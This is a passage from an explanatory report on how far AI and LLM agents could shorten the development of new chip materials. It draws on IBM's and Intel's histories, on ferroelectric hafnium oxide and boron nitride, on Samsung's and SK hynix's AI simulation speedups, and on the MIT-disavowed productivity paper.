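In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language model writes recipes for a real sputtering machine. The researchers judge the resulting films by how they reflect X-rays and compare the results with those from a human-written recipe. The paper describes this as the first such test of a language model in a real deposition campaign. For ALD, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) proposes separate tests of an agent's knowledge of the chemistry, its use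 of the machine and its ability to tune a process, so that a fluent answer about precursors isn't mistaken for laboratory skill.

Agents can also carry out a whole series of film experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had agents run 18 depositions of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, without human help. The agents wrote down explanations of how temperature affects the film, then tested conditions that should fail as well as ones that should succeed. They found that good crystals form only between 650 and 690 degrees. Engineers may trust this result more than an unexplained recipe because it is a rule they can read and test. The study gives no acceleration factor because people did not run a second series for comparison. An earlier system, described in *Operating advanced scientific instruments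 with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025), read the temperature and speed for coating a polymer film from a published paper and passed them to a robot. Reusing known settings may save a laboratory more experiments than a better search would.

Self-driving laboratories have advanced most with films they can make and test within minutes. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes a German line that makes solar cells from liquid inks, with an estimated output of 216 devices per working day. A later machine from the same group varied ten settings and made cells that convert more than 23% of light into electricity. A chip laboratory can reach similar speeds with simple test films, but complete DRAM capacitors take far longer to make. A search that needs hundreds of them would be slow even if AI chose each one well.

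## How long earlier chip materials took to reach production

Choosing experiments better shortens a project only if those experiments are what delay it. Earlier chip materials give some idea of how often they do. IBM took about eight and a half years to get from its first wafers with electroplated copper wiring to selling chips, although it knew from the start that it wanted copper. Intel took about nine years to get from starting its search for a new gate insulator to volume production, including four years after it had working transistors. Samsung has also worked on ferroelectric hafnium oxide and amorphous boron nitride, two newer materials that no major memory maker yet sells in volume.

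| Material | First laboratory result | First working device | First volume product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring (IBM) | Plated wafers, around the start of 1990 | Prototype chips, by 1995 | 1998 |
| Hafnium-based gate insulator (Intel) | Search began in the late 1990s | Transistors, mid-2003 | Late 2007 |
| Ferroelectric hafnium oxide | Research from 2007, published in 2011 | Transistors, 2011 | None from a major memory maker |
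| Amorphous boron nitride | Published in 2020 | None announced | None |

### Copper wiring

Chipmakers used aluminium wiring until the late 1990s, although copper has about 40% less resistance. Engineers had tried for more than 30 years to put copper on chips, according to IBM's *Copper interconnects*. But copper atoms drift into silicon and spoil its electrical properties, and a few stray atoms could contaminate machines that also processed aluminium chips. Engineers also had no good way to shape copper as they shaped aluminium, by depositing a solid film and etching away everything except the wires.

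IBM's researchers reversed the order by first cutting trenches into the insulator, then lining them with a barrier, filling them with copper in an electroplating bath and polishing off the surplus. The team plated its first wafers this way around the start of 1990, according to *Copper On-Chip Interconnections*, by IBM's Panos Andricacos. Within a few months, the team knew that plating gave better copper than any other method it was testing. With the right additives in the bath, copper grows faster near the bottom of a trench than near the top, so the trench fills without a void.

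In 1991 IBM adopted the copper process for a planned chip based on bipolar transistors, an older type. Two years later the programme nearly ended. The researchers were trying to replace the insulator at the same time as the metal, and the plastic they had chosen, polyimide, was too soft for manufacturing. IBM was also short of money and was moving from bipolar chips to CMOS, the type that dominates today, so the copper process no longer had a product to go into.

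The team returned to silicon dioxide in 1994 and began to fill the wires and the vertical connections between them in one step, which was cheaper. IBM's chip plant in Vermont gave the researchers a list of nine obstacles and six weeks to show they could overcome them. By 1995 the new wiring had passed product-level tests, Edelstein (2017) recalls in *One big wire change from 1997 still helping chips achieve tiny scale*. Edelstein, who led that work, says development and qualification then took two more years. IBM announced the technology in September 1997. Andricacos dates the first product shipments to June 1998, while IBM (1998) announced the first copper microprocessors on 1 September that year.

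### Hafnium-based gate insulators

By 2003 the silicon dioxide under the gate of Intel's transistors was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms, and a lot of current leaked through it. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by four Intel engineers, describes the search for a replacement, which began in the late 1990s. It lists eight candidates, all compounds of metals such as titanium, tantalum, zirconium and hafnium. The team tested them in simple capacitors rather than complete transistors to get results quickly.

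For the first two years, every candidate performed poorly. Charge got stuck where the insulator met the gate electrode, so a capacitor behaved differently each time the team charged it. The team's two methods of depositing the films caused the problem, because they left surfaces that were very smooth by ordinary standards but still had gaps where charge could collect. When the team switched to atomic layer deposition (ALD), the hafnium and zirconium films became much more stable.

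Transistors with the new films then needed too much voltage to turn on and switched too slowly. Intel and others used simulations to trace the slow switching to vibrations in the insulator that disturbed electrons in the channel. The simulations also indicated that a metal gate, which holds hundreds of times as many electrons as the usual silicon one, would screen out the vibrations, and experiments confirmed this. Intel now needed two new metals, one for each type of transistor in its chips, and many of its attempts to find them failed. The team built its first good transistors of both types in mid-2003.

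That November, Intel (2003) said the materials could be in its processors as early as 2007. The development team still had to make both types of transistor on the same wafer, at a much smaller size. Many metals could not survive the heating that repairs the silicon after an earlier step, so Intel deposited the gate metals after the heating. Many competitors thought this too difficult. By late 2004 the team had enough evidence for Intel to commit to the design for its next generation of processors. A memory test chip with over a billion transistors worked in January 2006, and the first processors followed a year later. Intel began volume production in the second half of 2007.

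Intel met a date it had set four years earlier. That date fit its schedule of introducing a new chip generation about every two years, so the schedule, as well as the engineering, probably determined how long this stage took.

### Ferroelectric hafnium oxide

A ferroelectric material stays electrically polarised when the voltage is switched off, and an opposite voltage reverses the polarisation, so a memory cell made from it can hold a bit without power. In one crystal form of hafnium oxide, the oxygen atoms can rest in either of two positions, which gives the two polarisations.

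According to eeNews Europe's *Qimonda's late legacy*, the research began in 2007 at the German DRAM maker Qimonda, where a doctoral student, Tim Böscke, was trying to improve hafnium oxide for ordinary capacitors. The ferroelectric form was a surprise. Qimonda became insolvent in 2009. *Ferroelectricity in hafnium oxide* (Böscke, Müller and colleagues, 2011) reported that films containing some silicon became ferroelectric if they crystallised under a covering layer, and described working transistors.

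Ferroelectric hafnium oxide had a big head start, because factories already used hafnium oxide as a gate insulator. Even so, *A computational study of hafnia-based ferroelectric memories* (2017) listed basic questions that researchers had to answer before anyone could make reliable products. These included what produces the ferroelectric form, how to control it during manufacturing and how it degrades in use.

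Endurance has been a particular problem. *Experimental Extraction and Simulation of Charge Trapping during Endurance of FeFET* (2021) studied transistors with a ferroelectric film in the gate. The transistors wore out because charge-trapping defects built up, while the film itself stayed ferroelectric. In DRAM-like designs, reading a bit erases it, so every read requires a write to restore it. In the 2026 Stanford lecture slides *Ferroelectrics*, Wong describes reaching 10¹¹ to 10¹² cycles across a whole memory array as an issue. A cell read ten million times a second would use up 10¹¹ cycles in less than three hours.

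In 2023 Samsung's SAIT made transistors that used up to 33% less power than ones with a conventional high-k insulator, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung SAIT Implements System Semiconductors with Enhanced Power Efficiency Using New Materials*. In November 2025 Samsung described flash memory that combines a ferroelectric with an oxide channel and could cut power use by up to 96%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Unveils NAND Tech to Cut Power by 96%* (2025).

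The flash design was still not a commercial product in March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung and NVIDIA Team Up on Ferroelectric NAND R&D* (2026). Samsung reportedly aims to make flash with 1,000 layers by 2030, and TrendForce describes ferroelectrics as key to that goal. If that chip uses them and arrives in 2030, it will come 19 years after the first publication. Wong's slides describe ferroelectric transistor memories as mostly at the "conceptual stage", with fewer than ten layers. In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec presented a working five-layer stack, which Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec achieves breakthroughs in ferroelectric memory research* (2026) places at the research stage.

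Smaller memories built into other chips are closer to the market. Fraunhofer IPMS's *Ferroelectric Memory* (2026) says the German institute and the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries have added ferroelectric cells to an existing industrial process. The Dresden start-up FMC, which builds on the Qimonda research, had its first wafers in production by August 2026 and might start selling its own memory chips in 2027, according to FMC (2026). A headline on FMC's *Stay ahead of the Memory Shift* page dates the start of mass production to February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the possible 2027 launch unless the headline refers to the first wafers.

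### Amorphous boron nitride

SAIT and the South Korean university UNIST reported amorphous boron nitride as an insulator for chip wiring in 2020. They found it by accident while testing whether they could deposit a crystalline form of boron nitride at low temperature, according to Asia Economy's *Semiconductors Get Smaller and Faster... Amorphous Boron Nitride Synthesis*. The film had a dielectric constant ($k$) of 1.78, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for the porous insulators then in use, Lee reported in the same newspaper. It grew at 400 degrees Celsius, cool enough to interest chipmakers. According to *Exploring Dielectric Properties in Models of Amorphous Boron Nitride* (2024), the material is stiff and needs no pores, so it could avoid the weakness of current low-k films.

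SAIT's Park Seong-jun said in 2020 that amorphous boron nitride needed more research before factories could use it. Much of the later work has been done on computers. *Impact of Hydrogenation on the Stability and Mechanical Properties* (2023) examined hydrogen's effect on the film and argued that only machine-learned methods can capture the forces in such a disordered material. Kaya, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Amorphous boron nitride as an ultrathin copper diffusion barrier for advanced interconnects*, used a machine-learned potential to simulate how well the film stops copper atoms. Their 2024 preprint said that an atomic layer deposition (ALD) film "with the correct composition" could be an ideal dielectric, so researchers still had to find a suitable deposition recipe.

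According to *From Amorphous to Amorphous-Crystalline Mixed-Phase Boron Nitride* (2026), researchers also still know little about how well these films carry away heat, which matters in densely packed wiring. The study grew its films at 800 to 1,000 degrees, far too hot for a chip with finished transistors. It used these temperatures to observe how crystals form in the material, so they aren't evidence against the 400-degree process. But six years after the discovery, no company has announced a chip that contains the material.

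### What caused the delays

The table sorts the delays by cause. The boundaries are rough, because engineers often discovered a deposition problem only when they built a device.

| Cause of delay | Copper | Hafnium gate insulator | Ferroelectric hafnium oxide | Amorphous boron nitride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the material | None | Part of about five years | Found by accident | Found by accident |
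| Depositing it | A few months | About two years | Crystal form hard to control | Still in research |
| Process integration | Most of 1990–95 | Metal gates, then scaling down in 2003–06 | Dense stacks still in research | Not reached |
| Reliability | Part of two years' development and qualification | Continued into 2006 or later | Endurance still a problem | Not reached |
| Waiting for a product | Planned bipolar chip dropped | Tied to the 2007 generation | Existing memory kept improving | Not reached |

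Better prediction would have done little to help find copper or the hafnium insulator, because IBM had one metal in mind and Intel's list had only eight compounds. Ferroelectric hafnium oxide is a better case for AI. The ferroelectric form's energy is only a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom above the most stable form's, so it would pass the stability filter in many of today's computer searches. A search for crystals with a switchable polarisation might well have found it before anyone saw it in a laboratory, although researchers would still have had to work out how to make a film in that form. The same search would have missed amorphous boron nitride, which has no repeating crystal structure.

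Intel's two lost years show a limit of choosing experiments by algorithm. Bayesian optimization could have tuned the original deposition methods with fewer tests, but if neither method could produce a good enough film, it would only have led to a poor result sooner. The team needed to try atomic layer deposition, which software could have suggested if someone had included it among the options or if an AI agent had been allowed to propose other methods. Such algorithms may help more directly with amorphous boron nitride, since researchers already know which properties they want and need a recipe that delivers them.

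The clearest historical example of prediction saving time comes from process integration, where simulations pointed Intel towards metal gates. Faster calculations might also have shortened the search for the two metals, which needed a suitable electron energy and, in the usual process, had to survive high heat. For copper, IBM might have used a good model of the finished structure to see the problems with polyimide before its team spent years on it. Fewer experiments would have helped both companies mainly by reducing the number of wafers they had to run through the factory one after another.

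The performance of ferroelectric memory can depend heavily on the layers around the ferroelectric. *Plasma-Engineered TiN Cuts Switching Voltage in Ultrathin Ferroelectric Memory Capacitors* (Jain, 2026) describes capacitors that switch fully at 0.6 volts and survived 10¹² cycles without breaking down. The ferroelectric was the familiar hafnium-zirconium oxide, and the improvement came from changing the electrode so that it oxidised less. AI could also search for better electrodes, but a search that ranked only ferroelectrics would have missed this improvement. The switching speeds expected in a real memory are extrapolated from larger capacitors.

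Predicting how atoms behave could not have kept IBM's bipolar chip in the company's plans. A new material also has to be better than an existing technology that keeps improving. Samsung says its latest flash memory has over 400 layers and stores about 58% more data per unit of area than the previous generation, an improvement it credits to bonding wafers together. Improvements like this reduce the pressure to adopt ferroelectrics. Shorter development would still help, because a company's product plans would have less time to change before the material is ready.

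### Tests that take a fixed time

Engineers use heat to speed up ageing because many failures start with atoms moving out of place. An atom needs a certain energy to break free from its neighbours, and thermal motion only occasionally provides it. The chance of this happening rises exponentially with temperature, so a moderate increase can produce years of wear in weeks.

IBM tested its copper wires for electromigration, in which a strong current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens. At 295 degrees Celsius and 2.5 million amperes per square centimetre, the copper wires lasted over 100 times as long as aluminium ones. Andricacos gives an energy barrier of about 0.92 electronvolts for the growth of copper grains, close to the value for atoms moving along grain boundaries. With that barrier, atoms move about 18,000 times as fast at 295 degrees as at 100, so one day of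 testing corresponds to roughly 50 years of use at 100 degrees, counting only the effect of heat.

Engineers may not know the barrier for a new material. A 1,000-hour test at 125 degrees represents almost nine years of use at 55 degrees if the barrier is 0.7 electronvolts, but only two and a half years if it is 0.5. Engineers can estimate the barrier by testing samples at several temperatures and comparing how quickly they fail. They can run these tests in parallel, but the coolest samples may take a long time to fail. A calculation can help with planning by predicting the barrier for a known type of failure, but a different type may limit the chip's life.

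Heating a ferroelectric cell also does not reduce the number of times it must switch in an endurance test. At ten million cycles a second, 10¹² cycles take about 28 hours and 10¹⁴ take almost four months. RAMXEED's *Research and Development of HZO FeRAM for Higher-Capacity FeRAM* reports capacitors that have reached 10¹⁴ cycles. A test of 10¹⁵ cycles at the same speed would last more than three years, so a team would have to cycle faster, raise the voltage or extrapolate from a shorter test.

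One 1,000-hour test takes up about 2% of a five-year project or 6% of a two-year one. Repeated tests cause longer delays. If a material passes only on the fifth attempt and each version needs the full test, the tests alone take almost seven months, not counting the time to make new wafers. AI can save time by predicting which recipe is likely to pass, or by spotting early signs that a test will fail.

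### What Samsung's five years could mean

Neither IBM nor Intel went from the start of a search to volume production in five years. If Samsung's baseline covers the same span, its past projects were much faster than theirs. That is possible, because replacing one familiar metal with another may be easier than redesigning the transistor. Samsung's rival SK hynix, for instance, is replacing tungsten with molybdenum in its 375-layer flash memory, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix moves 375-layer NAND into mass production, replacing tungsten with molybdenum* (2026).

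These histories are weak evidence for a typical duration. Only two of the four materials have reached volume production, and both are famous successes that the companies' own engineers describe. Abandoned materials are missing, although according to Wong's slides, companies gave up on phase-change memory, which stores bits in a material that switches between crystalline and amorphous forms. Including such failures would make development look slower and riskier. On the other hand, a team starting now has better tools than IBM and Intel had, even before it adds AI. Both companies worked without today's potentials and search algorithms, and Intel had to adopt ALD for a use that was new to it.

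Samsung may instead be counting only the years from the start of a search until a candidate is confirmed in the laboratory. This fits the announcement better, since Choi spoke about finding promising candidates and probably works at a research institute. It also fits Intel's history. If Intel's search began in 1998, it took about five years to produce good transistors and another four to reach production. AI can shorten the first five years more easily than the last four, because they involve many choices between materials, recipes and electrodes, and fewer full passes through a factory.

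If Samsung means the whole path from search to production, the two-year target is much harder to meet. Even if Intel had found its material instantly, it would still have needed four years to develop it. IBM needed about three years to reach production after its new wiring had passed product-level tests.

Under the narrower reading, a faster search may still bring the product forward by less than the time it saves. If Intel had found its materials in two years instead of five, it could have finished the remaining four years of work in 2004. But new chip generations were due in 2003, 2005 and 2007, so the insulator would probably have gone into the 2005 chips, only two years earlier than it did, even though the search was three years shorter. Samsung's yearly HBM generations could shorten the wait for the next generation, but only if that generation also uses a DRAM process that can use the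 new material.

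## What Samsung and other companies report from their own use

Companies that use AI in chip research report that it makes some calculations 30 times as fast, or even thousands of times as fast. These figures cover only computing time. None of the companies discussed below appears to have published how long it took to develop a chip material before and after it adopted AI, or named a material found by AI that is in volume production. One well-known paper claimed to measure the effect of AI in a company's materials laboratory, but the author's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disavowed it in 2025.

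### Samsung's faster chip simulations

On 9 November 2026, two weeks after Choi's talk, Lee Seong-yeop of Samsung's Semiconductor R&D Center spoke at an Nvidia event in Seoul. Lee said a simulation that used to take about a day on ordinary processors now took tens of seconds to about a minute on graphics processors (GPUs). Park Ji-eun quotes Lee as saying this was 1,000 to nearly 4,000 times faster.

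The simulation calculates how heat spreads through a chip and how the chip deforms. Copper expands about six times as much as silicon when heated, which can bend a chip or pull its layers apart. A conventional program divides the chip into a grid of small cells and solves equations that link each cell to its neighbours. A layer one centimetre square and 10 micrometres thick would need 10¹⁵ cells if each were 10 nanometres wide, far too many to solve directly.

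One of two ways Samsung reduces this work is domain decomposition, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Showcases AI-Driven Semiconductor Engineering Research and Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026). This method splits the chip into regions, solves each separately and exchanges information across their boundaries until the solutions agree.

For example, suppose a metal bar is 10 centimetres long, with one end at 100 degrees and the other at 20, so that its temperature settles into a straight line between the two. A program that can handle only 6 centimetres at a time covers the bar with two overlapping regions, from 0 to 6 centimetres and from 4 to 10. It starts with a guess of 20 degrees at the 6-centimetre mark. Solving the left region then gives 46.7 degrees at 4 centimetres. Solving the right region with that value as its boundary gives 37.8 degrees at 6 centimetres, which replaces the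 original guess. Each round cuts the error by more than half. After five rounds, the estimate there is 51.4 degrees, and the correct answer is 52.

In Samsung's version, an AI model predicts how each region responds to the conditions at its edges. Samsung can use the same model for many regions and train it on simulations of small pieces instead of whole chips. But an error in one region can spread to its neighbours, so Samsung builds physical constraints into the model. For example, a constraint could require the heat leaving one region to equal the heat entering the next.

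The other method is homogenization, which replaces a complicated structure with a uniform block that behaves the same way on average. For a stack of flat layers of two materials, the block's thermal conductivity $\kappa$ follows from simple formulas:

$$\kappa_{\text{along}} = f\kappa_1 + (1-f)\kappa_2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{across}} = \left[\frac{f}{\kappa_1} + \frac{1-f}{\kappa_2}\right]^{-1}$$

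Here $f$ is the share of the first material. Copper has a thermal conductivity of about 400 watts per metre-kelvin and silicon dioxide about 1.4, so a stack with equal parts of each has a conductivity of about 201 along the layers but only 2.8 across them. A program can use those two numbers instead of representing every layer. Real wiring is too irregular for such formulas, so Samsung uses AI to predict the average conductivities.

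Son Hee-jung (손, 2026), in *삼성·SK하닉, 엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 가속*, accurately sums up Samsung's work as using AI to predict the properties of materials. These properties are averages over structures that engineers have already designed, from materials they have already chosen, so Samsung is not predicting new compounds.

### What the 1,600-fold speedup compares

Nvidia's account of one case gives more detail than Lee's range. EconoTimes' *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the new calculation took 41 seconds and the old one about 18 hours, a ratio of roughly 1,600. The old calculation ran on a 32-core processor with a finer grid, while the new one ran on GPUs with a coarser grid and AI-predicted properties. The speedup therefore reflects the changes in hardware and grid as well as the use of AI.

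Samsung's rival SK hynix reports speeding up a similar whole-chip analysis by over 30 times compared with a processor running 32 parallel threads, mainly by spreading the work over several GPUs and reusing calculations from small areas. If the same kind of gain accounts for a factor of 30 in Samsung's 1,600-fold speedup, a factor of about 53 remains. The coarser grid could explain all of that, since making cells 3.8 times as wide in each direction reduces their number by a factor of about 53. This is a rough estimate, because the two companies analysed different chips and computing time doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of cells.

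Without AI, though, a grid that coarse might give a useless answer. AI's contribution is to keep the result accurate with fewer cells, so the most important number is the difference between the coarse and fine results. Neither Park nor EconoTimes reports it. An error of 10 degrees may not matter to an engineer comparing two layouts, but for a chip at about 100 degrees Celsius, assuming an energy barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, it would change the predicted lifetime by a factor of 1.8.

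The time an engineer saves also depends on how many times they run the simulation. If preparing a model of the chip takes 16 hours, the total time for a single run falls from 34 hours to 16, about twice as fast. For twenty variants of the same design, it falls from 376 hours to just over 16, or 23 times as fast. According to Park, Samsung also plans to have AI build the simulation models and check the results. That could save more time than speeding up the 41-second calculation further.

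Training the AI also takes computing time. Nvidia's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* describes surrogate models of this kind as AI trained on data from conventional simulations. If producing that data takes as much computing as 500 ordinary simulation runs, the model starts to save computing time only after about 500 uses. Training on small regions or reusing one model for several chips lowers that threshold.

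Outsiders can check some of this. The method has a long history outside AI, and Nvidia offers PhysicsNeMo to other developers. An independent group could repeat the comparison on an invented chip, but would need Samsung's layouts to repeat it on Samsung's own chips. Nvidia sells the GPUs that run the new calculation, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

### Why this is not material discovery

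A heat simulation needs material properties as inputs. It can't suggest a new dielectric, or predict whether a precursor will evaporate cleanly or how much current will leak through a film. It is useful later in a materials project, during process integration, when it might show that a new metal would crack the insulator around it. In Hwang's report, Koo listed problems with replacing copper, including long-term reliability and patterning. Heat simulation is mostly relevant to reliability and hardly at all to patterning.

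Avoiding one failed pass through the factory would still save about three months. That kind of help proved valuable at Intel, where simulations led the company towards metal gates.

Some of Samsung's other work with Nvidia is closer to the search for materials. Samsung is adding Nvidia software to sMOL, its platform for running DFT on molecules, to speed up the calculations. According to EconoTimes, selected calculations ran up to five times as fast from start to finish. The companies are also looking at faster ways to train and run AI models of atoms, the kind of model SAIT tested in its 2023 benchmark.

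Molecular DFT suits precursors and resists, which are molecules, better than the crystals that end up in a capacitor. A fivefold speedup lets chemists screen five times as many molecules in the same computing time. Alternatively, they could study molecules with about 1.7 times as many electrons, since the time for a standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Samsung also wants five times as many candidates, but five times as many calculations don't produce five times as many good molecules. If chemists have already screened the most promising molecules, the extra calculations go to less promising ones.

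### New hires and usable data

Samsung hired two AI specialists in August 2026, including Han Bohyung, a Seoul National University professor who is in charge of models. Han specialises in deep learning and computer vision, which Park Ji-eun describes as learning to recognise objects and patterns from large sets of images. Chip laboratories produce many such images because engineers inspect films and etched structures under electron microscopes.

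The other new executive, Han Taerin, managed engineers at Meta and will build what Samsung calls "AI-ready data". Park Yu-min reports in *삼성전자, 딥러닝·데이터 전문가 영입…반도체 AX 가속* (박, 2026) that Samsung wants to apply AI across chip design, processing and manufacturing. Neither report mentions new materials as a goal, but the same data would help in searching for them.

Samsung's own records contain details that published papers often leave out, such as failed recipes, the machine that made each film and what happened to the film in later steps. An algorithm can learn as much from a bad film as from a good one if someone recorded how it was made. Company records are often hard to use this way because teams may give the same measurement different names or store it in a format only one machine can read.

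A simple calculation shows how much a missing label can cost. Suppose a team wants to know whether a higher temperature makes a film thicker. It has two deposition machines, and one makes films 0.4 nanometres thicker than the other, so a film from either is 0.2 nanometres away from the average of the two. Apart from that, films vary at random by about 0.05 nanometres. The number of films needed at each temperature is

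$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the variation between films and $\mathrm{SE}$ is the uncertainty the team will accept in the difference between the two temperatures. For an uncertainty of 0.05 nanometres, the team needs 34 films at each temperature if the records don't say which machine made which film. If they do, and a model has already learned the difference between the machines, two films are enough. Good labels would cut the number of experiments by 94% in this example, without any improvement in the search algorithm.

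Engineers would notice a difference that large, but a modern process has dozens of smaller ones that nobody tracks by hand. Data helps least when a material is new. Samsung may have thousands of records for hafnium oxide and none for a three-metal oxide that no one has deposited before. A model could still learn from old records how the machines behave and how familiar precursors react, so engineers could skip some of the first experiments.

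In March 2026, Yong Ho Song, the head of the AI Center in Samsung's chip division, presented a strategy of using AI agents to optimise design, engineering and manufacturing together instead of one stage at a time (Samsung, 2026). Such an agent could warn chemists that a later etching step would destroy a promising new film, but it would need records from the chemists and the etching team in compatible formats. Hwang Se-woong and Park Ji-eun reported that the division planned to show examples from design and manufacturing at Samsung's AI forum in September, which suggests that the company is further along in those areas than in materials.

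### SK hynix, Applied Materials and Lam Research

The table shows what Samsung and two other companies say they have sped up, or plan to.

| Company | What gets faster | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Heat and deformation analysis | About 1,600 times | Finer grid on a 32-core processor |
| Samsung | Selected DFT calculations on molecules | Up to 5 times | Same platform without Nvidia's software |
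| SK hynix | Heat and deformation analysis | Over 30 times | 32-thread processor |
| SK hynix | Prediction of etched shapes | Tens of times | Its conventional simulation |
| Applied Materials | Materials and device simulation | Up to 10 times | Same simulator without Nvidia's software |
| Applied Materials | Research to volume production | Up to twice as fast (aim) | Typical 10 to 15 years |

SK hynix's etching model is the most relevant to a laboratory. Son, a team leader at the company's research institute, said at the Seoul event that a real etching process has at least five steps and that a single step has more than ten settings, according to Park Ji-eun's *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026).

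If every step had ten settings and engineers considered two values for each, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible recipes. An AI model that predicted one result per second would need over 35 million years to evaluate them all. SK hynix therefore still needs engineers or a search algorithm to choose which recipes to evaluate, even with a fast model. But the model lets it try many more recipes before it etches a wafer, and one stated purpose is to reduce how often the company has to make real chips. The reports don't include the number of wafers saved so far.

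The team leader said that new machines and materials arrive with every yearly product, which leaves little time to make a model accurate, and that early research produces few experimental results to train it on. To address this, SK hynix uses a small amount of data to train a model that matches its conventional simulation, then uses the model to generate more data. The generated data extends the simulation's predictions to many more recipes, but it can't correct them. If the simulation incorrectly predicts how a new material etches, the generated data will contain the same mistake, which only measurements on real wafers would reveal.

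In December 2025, Nvidia published a technical guide to building such models, using SK hynix's work as the example. Engineers elsewhere can follow it with their own data, so this claim is easier to test than most. By contrast, Asia Business Daily claims in the headline of *Nvidia* that the collaboration made chip processes 360 times as efficient. "Efficient" could refer to computing time, energy or cost, so the number is of little use without the original comparison.

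Applied Materials, the American equipment maker, has used Nvidia's software to make its Ginestra simulator up to ten times as fast. Nvidia's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* says engineers can now run thousands of "virtual experiments" on combinations of materials and reaction pathways, and that density functional theory (DFT) simulations that used to take five days are now faster. If Samsung counts simulations like these as avoided laboratory tests, its 80% target will be much easier to reach.

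Applied Materials also gives one of the few public figures for the whole path to production, typically 10 to 15 years. That is longer than IBM needed for copper or Intel needed for its gate insulator. Applied's figure covers technologies in general, some of which involve much more than one material. Still, it makes it more likely that Samsung's five years cover only part of the path.

Applied is building the EPIC Center in Silicon Valley, where chipmakers and suppliers will work alongside its engineers. The company designed the centre to cut the time from early research to full-scale manufacturing by as much as half, or 5 to 7.5 years. It expects to spend about $5 billion on the centre over time as customers' projects begin, but warns investors that such expectations are not guarantees.

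When Applied Materials launched its EPIC Center in May 2023, Samsung's chip technology chief looked forward to "faster and deeper collaboration" (Song, 2023, *Applied Materials EPIC Center Launch*). Samsung became the centre's first founding member in February 2026. According to Evertiq (2026), the two companies will work on technologies several generations ahead, including new materials, deposition, etching and future memory designs. Samsung's main rival, SK hynix, has also joined, so the centre may help Samsung keep up more than get ahead.

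Most of the time savings expected from EPIC do not depend on AI. Prabu Raja, who runs Applied's chip equipment business, says the centre is meant to develop key steps across the whole manufacturing process in parallel. A chipmaker normally waits for a finished machine before working out how to use it. At EPIC, its engineers can test a new film on an early version of the machine while Applied is still changing the design. This overlap could shorten process integration, the stage that computer searches for materials affect least. It also makes Samsung's own target harder to judge, because if a material reaches production sooner, AI and EPIC may both have contributed.

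The centre was due to open in 2026. Even if a project that starts there this year takes half the usual time, it won't reach volume production before 2031. Until then, outsiders can check whether the centre has opened and who has joined, but not whether it halves development time.

Lam Research is also working with Nvidia to speed up simulations of the plasma reactors used for etching and deposition, but Nvidia's account includes no figure. Lam's contest between engineers and algorithms is much better evidence, though it is older and used a simulator. Lam's researchers published what each side knew, what each recipe cost and how often the algorithms lost. None of the 2026 announcements includes comparable detail.

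### The paper that MIT disavowed

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper that seemed to supply the missing measurement. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. According to the paper, the company randomly chose the order in which teams received an AI tool for generating new materials, so researchers could compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it.

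The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that new product prototypes rose by 17%. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because they were worse at picking good materials from the AI's suggestions. It also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and the press covered it widely.

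In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science contacted Acemoglu and Autor, according to The Wall Street Journal. The scientist questioned how the tool worked and how a laboratory that specialists had never heard of could have made such gains. The two economists took these concerns to MIT, which reviewed them confidentially. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked that the paper be withdrawn from the preprint server and from consideration at a leading economics journal, and said its author was no longer at the university.

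MIT cited student privacy and didn't publish the review, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found. There is no reason to use any of the paper's numbers, even those that look plausible. The paper reported a larger rise in materials than in products, which fits the argument that later stages limit the gains from a faster search, but an invented or badly measured result could fit it just as well.

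The affair also showed how hard it is to check research done inside a company. The paper didn't name the laboratory, and readers couldn't examine the data or the materials. A chemist would have asked sooner what the new materials were, but the paper impressed economists largely because of its design, which would have been excellent if the data had been sound.

Without this paper, there is little field evidence on whether AI makes materials researchers more productive. The largest study that covers the field is based on publications rather than laboratory work. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences, including materials science, and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But this may be because productive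 scientists are more likely to adopt AI, and publication counts are a poor measure of success in developing materials that work in chips.

Hao and colleagues also found that the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5% with AI, possibly because AI draws researchers to areas with plenty of data. In chip materials, those areas are the familiar oxides and nitrides. A company that focuses on these because its models have plenty of data on them could find more candidates while exploring fewer kinds of material.
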